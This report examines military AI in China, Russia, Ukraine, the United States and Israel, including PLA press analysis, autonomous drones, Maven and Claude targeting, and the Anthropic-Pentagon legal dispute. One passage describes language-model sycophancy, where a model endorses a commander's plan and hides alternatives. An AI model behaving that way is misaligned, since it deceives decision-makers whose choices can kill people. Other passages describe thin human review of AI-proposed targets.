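Jaehwan Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University in Tokyo, studied what the PLA tells its own members about AI. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) draws on the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the armed forces. Lim collected more than 145,000 articles from January 2018 to June 2026 and selected about 57,000 that dealt with AI, command or party control.

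A computer then searched the full text for combinations of Chinese keywords. An article counted as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave the final decision, or responsibility for it, to a human commander, in phrases such as "the commander decides". There were 45 such articles in 2018 and 153 in 2025.

That is a 3.4-fold rise, but the newspaper was also publishing far more about AI. Articles mentioning AI rose from 967 to 2,513 over the same years, so the share affirming the commander's authority rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1%. Articles linking AI to command roughly tripled, which accounts for most of the increase. The counts show that enthusiasm for AI has not displaced the older message, but not that the PLA has become much more insistent on it. A keyword search also gives a passing mention of the principle the same weight as a long argument for it.

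The newspaper's writers mostly defend human command on practical grounds, arguing that only a person can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. Lim counts well over 20 arguments about commanders and battlefields for every one about party control. Lim treats this ratio with caution, because an officer who wants to protect his profession from political interference would have good reason to write about the battlefield.

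Nothing appears in the newspaper without official permission, so the articles are not evidence of what officers privately believe or of what the PLA would do in a war. The United States should be cautious about treating "the commander decides" as an enforced safety rule.

Lim discusses this message alongside the purges of the officers who are supposed to make the decisions. On 24 January 2026 China's defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of its Joint Staff Department. They were the last two men at the top of the PLA with substantial operational experience. Of the six men Xi had appointed to the commission in 2022, only Zhang Shengmin was left, and he had spent his career enforcing party discipline.

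This purge went further than earlier ones. Those had concentrated on officers in charge of buying equipment and promoting people, and Xi had rarely dismissed operational commanders, according to the China Leadership Monitor. Lim cites an estimate that barely a fifth of the PLA's key leadership posts now have a permanent holder. In August 2026, newly promoted full generals took over important commands, but many other senior posts still seemed to have acting or unconfirmed holders, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Zhang and Liu were expelled in September. An editorial in the PLA's newspaper said that their removal would promote the military's "purity and honour", according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026).

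The rest of Lim's account is mostly interpretation. Lim suggests that both the purges and the drive for AI stem from Xi's distrust of his army's competence. On this view, Xi removes commanders he distrusts and hopes that machines will make up for the loss. Xi could fill the vacancies at a single meeting of the party's Central Committee, so Lim thinks he must find the gaps acceptable, either because he puts loyalty ahead of readiness or because he runs operations through his own staff and regards the commission as largely ceremonial.

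The timing fits this only loosely. The requests in the main Georgetown study date from 2023 and 2024, well before Zhang and Liu were purged, and the PLA had been planning for intelligentized warfare for years by then. China would probably be buying much of the same software even if Xi trusted all his generals. The American military, which has had no comparable purge, is buying targeting and planning systems too.

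### False reports and bad data

Lim's second argument is stronger because it depends less on guessing Xi's motives. Officers who have watched their superiors disappear have a reason to report only good news. A planning system that learns from inflated readiness reports will assign brigades to operations they can't carry out. The plan's precision will also make it look more trustworthy than the commander's word.

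The problem affects some military AI systems more than others. Software that recognises ships in satellite images is less exposed because it learns from the images themselves. Readiness, logistics and personnel systems rely on forms filled in by people whose careers can depend on the answers. Lim points out that a leader who distrusted his commanders would want these systems most.

The PLA clearly knows that data can be bad. About 340 articles in Lim's collection link AI to the quality or management of data. The annual count rose from nine in 2018 to 77 in 2025, and there were another 71 in the first half of 2026. Some contain technically competent warnings, such as that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets. The phrase for data fabrication appeared six times in 2025 and 24 times in the first half of 2026. New disciplinary rules at the end of 2025 also included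 warnings against "false war-preparedness" and "fabricated training results".

Lim searched in several ways for an article that connected these worries by arguing that pressure to misreport could corrupt the data that military AI learns from, and found none. The obvious explanation is that nobody can write in the Central Military Commission's newspaper that its chairman's purges are teaching officers to lie. Chinese officers may still understand the problem well and discuss it in private or in classified reports.

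Lim replies that an army cannot fix a problem it is not allowed to mention in its own press. This is slightly overstated, because armies fix many problems in secret, and the PLA could check reports with surprise inspections or sensors that record whether an engine starts. But an officer would need some courage to propose a check that was likely to embarrass his superiors.

No one outside China has yet shown that false reports have damaged a particular Chinese AI system. The argument is a prediction based on how frightened organisations behave, supported by the leadership's own complaints about faked readiness. Bad data could also have causes other than the purges. An older CSET study found that Chinese experts were already worried about how the PLA collected and managed military data, and about its weak testing standards. The PLA also lacks much of the data that comes from fighting, such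 as recordings of enemy radars in action.

In June 2026 the newspaper came close to the forbidden subject in an article warning about AI sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear (Liu, 2026, *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*). Models learn this partly from human feedback, because people tend to give higher ratings to answers they agree with. The article called sycophancy a "severe threat" to the PLA because a model could endorse a commander's plan, ignore the alternatives and make a disastrous decision look well supported.

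This is a problem for any army that uses language models, including the American one, but it would be worse in an army where the staff are also afraid to disagree. If a general asks his officers and his software whether an attack will succeed and gets the same flattering answer from both, he may think he has two independent opinions.

### Russia's drones

Russia has taken up AI largely to deal with jamming. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video feed and steers it by radio, and the enemy tries to cut that link. The drone often loses contact in the last few hundred metres before the target. Software solves this by locking onto a vehicle and steering the drone the rest of the way without the pilot.

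In October 2026 Li Jianping and Ji Fengzhu, officers at China's National Defence University, surveyed foreign systems in *人工智能重塑现代战争指挥保障体系* (roughly, "AI is reshaping command support in modern war"), published on 中国军网, the Chinese military's news site. They describe Svod, a new Russian command system that combines information from drones, satellites and other sources on a shared map for front-line units. They also write that Russia's Geran-2 and Lancet drones carry AI modules for recognising targets. They say a commander only has to mark out an area and set limits, and the drones then search and attack by themselves.

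That probably overstates what the Russian weapons can do. In 2025 most small attack drones on both sides still had human pilots. The ordinary Geran-2, Russia's version of the Iranian Shahed, flew to coordinates that someone had entered before launch.

In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported that the V2U, an attack drone Russia was using around the city of Sumy, could search for and select targets on its own. If so, it meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. Its computer was a small Chinese board with an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, a type of processor used in robots and cameras.

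American rules forbid selling these modules to Russia, but they are small, cheap and used by companies all over the world. That makes them much harder to control than the chips in a large data centre, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and usually come in racks. Russia therefore depends on foreign chips, but its supply is hard to cut off. The American lead in frontier models makes little difference to weapons that use these modules, because their recognition software has to be small enough to run on board.

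Much of Russia's early drone effort came from outside the defence ministry. Volunteers raised money online, assembled drones from Chinese parts and taught soldiers to fly them. Ushkuynik, a private group in Novgorod, built a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable, which makes it immune to radio jamming. Russian troops used it in the Kursk region from August 2024. The cable also gives the pilot a clear picture until impact, which removes one of the best reasons for making a drone autonomous.

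The state has since taken more control. In 2024 the defence ministry created Rubicon, a centre that runs elite drone units and develops their equipment, and in November 2025 Russia announced that its unmanned forces had become a separate branch of the military. This should help successful designs spread, because volunteers had supplied different units with different drones and could not make the army adopt common standards.

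Commanders' personal power can also waste skills the Russian army needs. In September 2024 two well-known drone operators, who went by Ernest and Goodwin, died in an infantry assault near Pokrovsk after their commander broke up their specialist unit. They had recorded a video blaming him. The defence minister ordered an inquiry only after pro-war bloggers made the case a scandal.

### Do rulers who distrust their officers trust machines?

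A ruler's wish for control could encourage or discourage the use of military AI. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs*, from NBR, an American institute that studies Asia, suggests that continuing corruption among senior officers could lead China's leaders to seek AI-enabled command to get around disloyalty. Software does not take bribes or form factions, and it could also let a small staff in Beijing follow a distant operation closely enough to give orders that a general would otherwise have given.

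On the other hand, the party has a long-standing rule that it "commands the gun", which would be hard to reconcile with giving a machine real authority. In 2024 Chinese researchers described a virtual commander with supreme authority, though only in computer war games, according to The EurAsian Times' *China Unveils World’s 1st Virtual Military Commander*. They built it partly because too few human commanders were available for the simulations.

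The PLA's political commissars, party officers who share authority with unit commanders, may also slow its use of AI. Larry Wortzel of the American Foreign Policy Council considers them a major obstacle to matching the American military in this area, according to The Washington Times (2025). An AI system that proposes a strike in ten seconds saves little time if two people then have to agree on it, though that delay might be useful in a crisis.

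In China, party control seems to encourage software that gives senior leaders more information, and possibly software that watches soldiers. It also seems to discourage anyone from saying publicly that a machine should make the final decision. It is much less clear whether party control affects the autonomy of the weapons themselves, because the purchase notices leave most of them out and the newspaper is a poor guide to secret programmes.

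Russia's experience suggests that war can matter more than either consideration. After the Wagner mercenaries' mutiny in June 2023, President Putin had at least as much reason as Xi to fear armed groups outside his control. Yet volunteers kept supplying drones, and engineers kept making them more autonomous, because the army needed weapons that still worked under jamming. China has not faced this pressure, but a war over Taiwan could quickly change its habits. Li and Ji themselves argue that fast algorithms also make mistakes quickly, so they want human checks on algorithms and a clear record of who is responsible.

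Unreliable Chinese military AI would carry both benefits and risks for the United States. If Xi's planning systems are using false readiness reports, the PLA would probably fight worse than he expects. But he might also be more willing to start a war over Taiwan, and he has removed the generals best placed to tell him that his software was wrong.

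## How are the United States, Israel and Ukraine bringing AI into their armed forces?

The United States, Israel and Ukraine have all used AI in combat in the past few years, while China's generals have to guess how their AI would perform in a war. All three countries have elected governments, but they differ a great deal in how fast they adopt AI, how closely people check it and what kinds of mistake they tolerate. This suggests that democracy alone does not make armies careful with AI.

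### How Maven proposes a target

Google, Project Maven's first main contractor, did not renew its contract after thousands of employees protested in 2018. The data company Palantir took over and built the Maven Smart System, which does far more than search drone video.

According to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*, Maven takes in data from more than 150 sources, including satellites, drones, radar, infrared sensors and intercepted signals. Algorithms trained on millions of labelled images pick out objects and mark them on the operator's screen. A yellow box means a possible target, and a blue outline means friendly forces or a place the military must not strike. Another program suggests which weapon and munition to use on each target, and a commander chooses among the options. American doctrine also requires staff to positively identify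 the target, weigh the likely harm to civilians and get a legal review before anyone fires.

Later, language models let staff question the system in ordinary English. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the model in early 2026 was Anthropic's Claude, and that the Pentagon decided to replace it after a dispute over the company's limits on its use.

With Maven, about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps reportedly matched the targeting output of the 2,000-person cell used during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. However, *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites tests by the same corps in 2024 in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those are the latest public results, and the software has changed a lot since then.

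Maven's use has kept growing despite its poor scores. A senior Pentagon official said in September that it had gone from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware had reported "more than 20,000 active users" in March, so the two figures probably measure different things. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven has also replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*).

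### The air campaign against Iran

The war with Iran in 2026 was the first big test of Maven with a frontier model attached. Kane and Chaudhry report that the American command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials say the military struck 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

The software could apparently have proposed many more targets. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official who said that image recognition had raised the number of targets the military could process from under 100 a day to 1,000, and that adding Claude had raised it to 5,000. At that rate Maven could have processed the whole campaign's targets in under three days, so something else must have limited the pace after the opening strikes, perhaps aircraft, munitions or human review.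 The Pentagon's AI chief has said that he is now shifting his attention from targeting to supply chains, because he doubts they could support such a campaign for months.

Nobody has published how often the identifications were right, which is the figure that matters most for safety. Kane and Chaudhry say that nobody inside the programme knows it either, a claim that is hard for outsiders to check. Steckler adds that the faster bombing did not bring strategic success.

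The worst known mistake was the American strike on a school in Minab, next to an Iranian naval base. Kane and Chaudhry put the death toll at 156, including 120 children, and Steckler at more than 175. A Ukrainian drone developer told Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and unconnected databases rather than a specific error by an AI system. Some targeting experts even think more automation would help, such as a program that checks each target against public maps and warns a human reviewer if something looks wrong. But reviewers who have to approve a thousand targets in a day are also more likely to miss outdated information.

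The software was more directly involved in an earlier case. In 2019, during the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) identifies the occupants, based on the survivor's account, as three farm labourers on their way home. Two died and the third lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim. It seems that Maven correctly detected a vehicle and that people then guessed wrong about who was inside.

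Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where the US military introduced Maven in December 2017, and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. The article's headline says that harm increased, but the military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so it is hard to know whether the software contributed.

### "Speed wins"

Weeks before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the whole department to move faster on AI. His memorandum of 9 January, issued by what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026), describes military AI as a race in which "speed wins". He told officials to get the newest models to the troops within 30 days of public release, and to make this a primary criterion when buying models. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) contrasts this deadline with the 18 months Microsoft took to make GPT-4 available on its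 top-secret government cloud.

The memorandum set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not written into law. It also launched seven showcase projects, including one for drone swarms and one for AI agents that would help with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Future AI contracts must allow "any lawful use". Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define "alignment", and may have meant agreement among offices rather than control of AI systems.

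The department has lagged behind the order. Kane and Chaudhry say it missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations. They also cite a mid-2026 survey of department decision-makers in which nobody reported getting security approval for a new system in under six months. Anthropic expects that a government could field new capabilities in "weeks, not years." That speed is official American policy, but it is not yet what usually happens. The 30-day period also starts only when a company releases its model, so if an American developer held a model back for safety work, most of the military would presumably have to wait too.

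### What happened to the older rules

Hegseth's memorandum kept the phrase "Responsible AI" but changed its meaning. The phrase now mainly requires models without "ideological 'tuning'" and without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. Officials must revise all existing AI guidance to match.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to check its systems. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the staff of its independent testing office, by nearly 74% according to Steckler and by roughly half according to Kane and Chaudhry. The office has since dropped nearly 100 programmes from its oversight list. The separate Responsible AI Office began writing clearer testing procedures in spring 2026, then lost staff to a buyout scheme and an order to return to in-person work. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, but Kane and Chaudhry's article is not hostile to military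 AI. They argue that officers will not use software that nobody has tested.

The main rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, has lasted longer. According to the Department of War's summary, the 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that weapons be shown to work under realistic conditions. It does not ban autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* quotes an official explanation that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and notes that the directive does not cover systems that are not weapons. That seems to exclude Maven, which only makes proposals.

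In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days to update the directive. That month a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the human-judgment requirement into law, according to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If Congress passed the bill, a defence secretary could no longer remove the requirement by rewriting a directive.

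The US military's targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a reprint of a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the Pentagon approved in April without announcing it. The revision anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and a human monitors it, and warns that future wars "may require" completely autonomous systems. It also cautions against relying too heavily on AI and adds material on avoiding civilian harm. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This can be consistent with the doctrine, which is about the future. In late September, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare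 Command’*).

### Why drones are harder than software

Steckler, a former Army aviation officer at the Centre for the Governance of AI, doubts that such orders will change the American military quickly. The paper draws on Steckler's service and on interviews with Pentagon officials, Ukrainian soldiers, defence companies and academics. It sorts the obstacles to change into eight kinds, and uses autonomous drones as its case study because they face nearly all of them.

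| Barrier | An example from the paper | What a war with a major power would change |
|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | The best recognition models that fit on small devices do about 30% worse than laboratory versions | Money and talent would help, but the hardest problems might remain |
| Cultural inertia | A general argued in 2016 that more drones would take money from manned aircraft | Officers would resist at first, then give way |
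| Bureaucratic processes | One office managed the Switchblade attack drone's airframe and another its munition | Approvals would speed up |
| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring an old drone, the Global Hawk | Most would disappear early |
| Industrial challenges | American drone makers depend on China for batteries and rare earths | The worst shortages would last for years |
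| Testing and evaluation | An unmanned Navy helicopter flew in 2013 but did not get clearance for operations until 2019 | Tests would be shorter, with some minimum standard |
| Integration | In 2024 a warship captain fighting the Houthis put off an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat | Units would still need new training, doctrine and supplies |
| Oversight | Pilots waited five minutes for permission to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s | Some steps would be faster, but commanders would still authorise force |

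Steckler describes how the Army began pairing an old reconnaissance drone, the Shadow, with Apache helicopters in 2014, although the drone took a long time to launch and could not fly in some weather that the Apaches could handle. Some units left their Shadows at home when they went to war. The Army kept the programme going until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Even after announcing that it would end the programme, the Army published papers praising it.

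Promotion in that squadron went to people who persisted and reported success, and junior leaders had few ways to pass bad news upwards, though nobody risked prison for admitting that the drone was useless. Democratic armies can therefore have a milder version of the false reporting that Lim expects in China.

The United States has also struggled to buy drones in large numbers. In 2023 the Biden administration promised that its Replicator programme would deliver several thousand autonomous systems within two years. By the August 2025 deadline it had delivered only hundreds, most of them Switchblades at roughly $100,000 each. Two officials who worked on Replicator blamed procurement rules and the way the services chose the aircraft. But the bureaucracy can evidently move fast when a product is simple and demand for it is strong enough. In summer 2025 a small company, SpektreWorks, won a $30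 million contract for a cheap attack drone copied from the Iranian Shahed, and the military was flying it in combat less than a year later.

Steckler's interviews are too few to show how common each problem is, and the paper doesn't measure how much delay each one causes. But it explains how the same military could double the number of Maven users in nine months and still miss its drone target. Maven runs on computers that headquarters already have and speeds up a job that staff already do.

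### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel has used AI to produce targets faster than its analysts could. One system, the Gospel, proposes buildings as targets, and another, Lavender, scores people on how likely they are to be militants. A former Israeli chief of staff said in 2023 that the military used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that its software produced 100 a day during the fighting of May 2021.

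Most of what outsiders know about Israel's wartime use of AI comes from *+972 Magazine* and its partner Local Call, which interviewed intelligence officers anonymously. They reported in April 2024 that Lavender had marked some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants early in the war. The officers estimated, based on a manual check of several hundred marks, that about 10% were wrong. That would mean roughly 3,700 people were marked despite having loose links to armed groups or none. Officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target, often only to confirm that it was a man. At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in just over 200 hours.

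The Gospel's reviewers also did not need to spend much time on each target, according to testimony to the two outlets that Science|Business cites.

The Israeli military disputed much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about words, because a database that ranks people by suspicion can be called a filing system or a targeting system, depending on how officers use the ranking. The 20-second claim is about practice, so a written rule requiring independent review cannot refute it, but records of individual decisions could settle the matter. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, points out that public reporting does not establish what data the Gospel uses, and that commanders cannot explain a strike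 if they cannot trace the information behind it.

Lavender's accuracy also can't be compared with Maven's. Maven's 60% was for recognising objects, while Lavender's 90% was for judging whether a person belonged to an armed group, which is a much vaguer question. The most serious allegation concerns a decision made by people rather than software. Officers told *+972* that their superiors accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior militant. The military denied the general charge that it disregarded proportionality.

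### Two weeks of testing in Ukraine

Ukraine's army was not especially eager for new technology at first. Some senior leaders dismissed small piloted attack drones, and later drones on fibre-optic cables, as too crude. They changed their minds because units without these drones were losing ground.

Testing and approving an unmanned system in Ukraine took one to two years before the full-scale invasion in 2022. Steckler reports that it can now take as little as two weeks. Much of the testing happens at the front, where soldiers try a product and tell the maker what went wrong. One soldier told Steckler that if something goes badly, "we simply stop using it." Units also earn points for strikes they can prove on video and spend them on equipment, so manufacturers soon learn which drones the troops prefer. According to Kreps, developers update Delta, the army's shared battlefield map, in days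 while units are using it.

This works because the products are cheap. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells an AI guidance module for $300. A March 2025 study found that such guidance raises the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, although the strikes are still imprecise. A unit would now need to launch one or two drones for each one that arrives, down from five to ten. If a module fails, the unit loses a few hundred dollars and has another drone ready.

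Jamming gives Ukraine, like Russia, a reason to want more autonomy. Heiko Borchert, an editor of *The Very Long Game*, a study of defence AI in 25 countries, told Science|Business that almost every country wants AI to assist people rather than replace them, but that Ukraine is a notable exception. Ukrainian officials argue that more autonomy is the responsible choice because nobody knows what a drone will do once it loses contact with its pilot.

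Even so, Ukraine still relies on human drone pilots, and trained more than 50,000 of them in 2025. The head of The Fourth Law has called reports about drone swarms "overstated". Fast adoption has also raised security concerns. Soldiers organised operations on Telegram until the government banned the app from official devices in September 2024, fearing that Russia could use it to track them.

### Speed, review and tolerance of error

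Ukraine has been the fastest of the three to field cheap hardware. The United States has adopted software quickly but most drones slowly. Israel had its targeting systems before the war in Gaza, but officers reportedly accepted the results more readily after the war began.

All three say that people make the decisions, but what those people do differs in practice. A Ukrainian drone pilot usually watches the target until the last few hundred metres of the flight, and sometimes until impact. An Israeli officer allegedly had 20 seconds to check a name. American doctrine requires several separate checks, but nobody has published how long they took in the Iran campaign.

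The three countries' tolerance of error depends on who bears the consequences. Ukrainian soldiers accept equipment that often fails, because they usually lose only a drone, though at worst a failure exposes their own unit. They are also fighting mostly on Ukrainian land, where a wrong target could be a fellow citizen. In Gaza, Lavender's alleged errors harmed Palestinians, who had no vote in Israel and no say over the system. American officers have traditionally been intolerant of equipment failures because one can end a career. Hegseth wants them to accept more such failures, which might be sensible for a $500 drone, but the same memorandum also covers software that proposes what to bomb.

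### Does threat matter more than democracy?

The United States, Israel and Ukraine are all democracies, so democracy alone can't explain the differences among them. Threat is an obvious alternative explanation, and changes within each country are better evidence for it than comparisons between them. Ukraine cut its testing time after Russia invaded, and the number of Maven users doubled in the months when the United States went to war with Iran. Borchert generalizes that "wars readjust your normative preferences."

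On the front line in Ukraine, enemy jamming seems to have influenced drone design more than either country's political system did. Russia is an autocracy, but its army has responded to jamming in much the same way as Ukraine's, and investigators have found the same family of Nvidia processors in drones from both sides.

Battlefield needs and domestic politics, as well as threat, shape how these countries use AI. Israel and Ukraine both went to war after attacks that shocked their populations, but they used AI quite differently. Israel controlled the sky over Gaza and had more bombs than known targets, so it wanted software that found targets. Ukraine could see plenty of Russian vehicles and needed drones that could reach them. No war prompted the United States to loosen its rules. Hegseth cut the testing office in 2025 and issued the 30-day rule before the Iran campaign began, under a president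 who had won an election promising less regulation. The previous elected government had issued the 2023 directive.

The comparison also depends on who was willing to talk. American officials publicise how many targets Maven can process, but have little reason to publicise its errors. Ukrainian companies have a commercial interest in how their drones are seen. The most damaging figures about Israel come from a few anonymous officers, and no Russian or Chinese officer has given journalists a comparable account of how carefully colleagues check an AI system's targets. Israel may therefore look worse than countries whose practice is just as bad but whose officers keep quiet. Published error rates are a poor basis for ranking the three countries, and the lack of a published rate does not show that an autocracy has a better record.

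Ukraine's two-week approvals are a response to an invasion and would be hard to reverse while the invasion lasts. The American 30-day rule is easier to change. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the presidential memorandum of June 2026 also requires it, so a new defence secretary could not drop it alone. However, a new president could cancel the rule without asking Congress.

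## Do democratic checks hold when a government acquires military and surveillance AI?

The safety argument for an American lead rests on the claim that democracies use AI more carefully because someone can stop a government that misuses it. Courts, lawmakers, journalists and voters usually do this, but a company can also refuse the military. Anthropic did so in 2026, and the dispute that followed is the best test so far of whether such checks work on military AI.

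### The two uses Anthropic refused

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using a special version, Claude Gov. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the history, relying mostly on undisputed facts. Anthropic let the military do more with Claude than it allowed the public, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

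These limits were only promises in a contract. Anthropic cannot read the military's prompts, nor can it change a model or switch it off after delivery. The Pentagon seemed content with the arrangement. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow the military and its contractors "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough and that a mistake could kill the wrong people. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI had made possible practices that existing law did not anticipate.

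In 2018, for example, the Supreme Court ruled in *Carpenter v. United States* that police generally need a warrant to get someone's long-term location history from a phone company. But federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without a warrant. An analyst could follow only a few people this way, but an AI system could combine the movements, purchases and posts of millions. Much of this might be legal, so a promise to obey the law would not prevent it.

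Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If that is true, the two sides were arguing about who sets the limits, not about any operation the Pentagon was planning.

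### From an ultimatum to a blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national security. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that Claude is both too dangerous to use and too important to do without.

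Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, this ban would have stopped Amazon and Google, which have military contracts, from renting Anthropic the computers it needs to train its models. Government lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for this wider ban.

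The paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, called Anthropic a "hostile party" in a four-page memo. Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. On 4 March Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe that Michael expected Anthropic to sabotage American weapons.

Hegseth had used two laws that are challenged in different courts, so Anthropic sued in both on 9 March. In California, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* quotes her rejecting "the Orwellian notion that an American company may be branded a potential adversary" for disagreeing with the government. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. It was reluctant to manage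 the Pentagon's suppliers "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That conflict was the war with Iran, in which the military was still using Claude.

On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost everything. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its speech, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the law allows. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

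### Why two laws gave two results

In 2010, Congress passed the law at issue in the California case out of concern that foreign suppliers could slip malicious code into military computers. It covers the risk that "an adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. Lin held that a supplier who openly insists on contract terms is not an adversary plotting sabotage. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but he sent six identical letters that did not discuss any.

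The 2018 law in the Washington case is broader than the 2010 law. It covers "any person", and its list of dangers ends with "otherwise manipulate" where the 2010 law has "otherwise subvert". Katsas reasoned that people can manipulate a product without meaning harm, and that Anthropic does this when it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. The majority accepted that the company may have "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 law, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

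Henderson replied that "manipulate" should mean something underhand, like the sabotage and malicious code listed alongside it. She wrote that, on the majority's reading, a contractor who dislikes the secretary's terms must accept them or "risk being designated a national security threat" (quoted in MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) suggests that, on this reading, a software company that can cut off customers for not paying their bills could count as a risk, because it could deny the government access. If so, the law would cover nearly every company that sells software to the government.

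The courts also reached opposite conclusions, from much the same timeline, about whether the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. Katsas pointed out that the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, and that the Pentagon had hired it anyway. The Pentagon kept negotiating after Amodei published an essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, as the extract in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) sets out. It acted only when Anthropic finally rejected the contract term. Lin noted that the two restrictions were also old, and that nobody had called them a security risk until the argument became public.

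Timing cannot show whether the government was reacting to Anthropic's public criticism or to its rejection of the Pentagon's terms, because Amodei's statement of 26 February contained both. Michael's memo is better evidence. He wrote that the risk from Anthropic had grown partly because it was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", which is hard to reconcile with a dispute that was only about a contract. Besides the designation, Lin was also judging the president's order to every agency and Hegseth's wider ban, both of which look much more like punishment than a decision to change suppliers.

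On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Unless the court steps in, the Pentagon can remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in military work, though other agencies can still buy it.

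### The Pentagon's case

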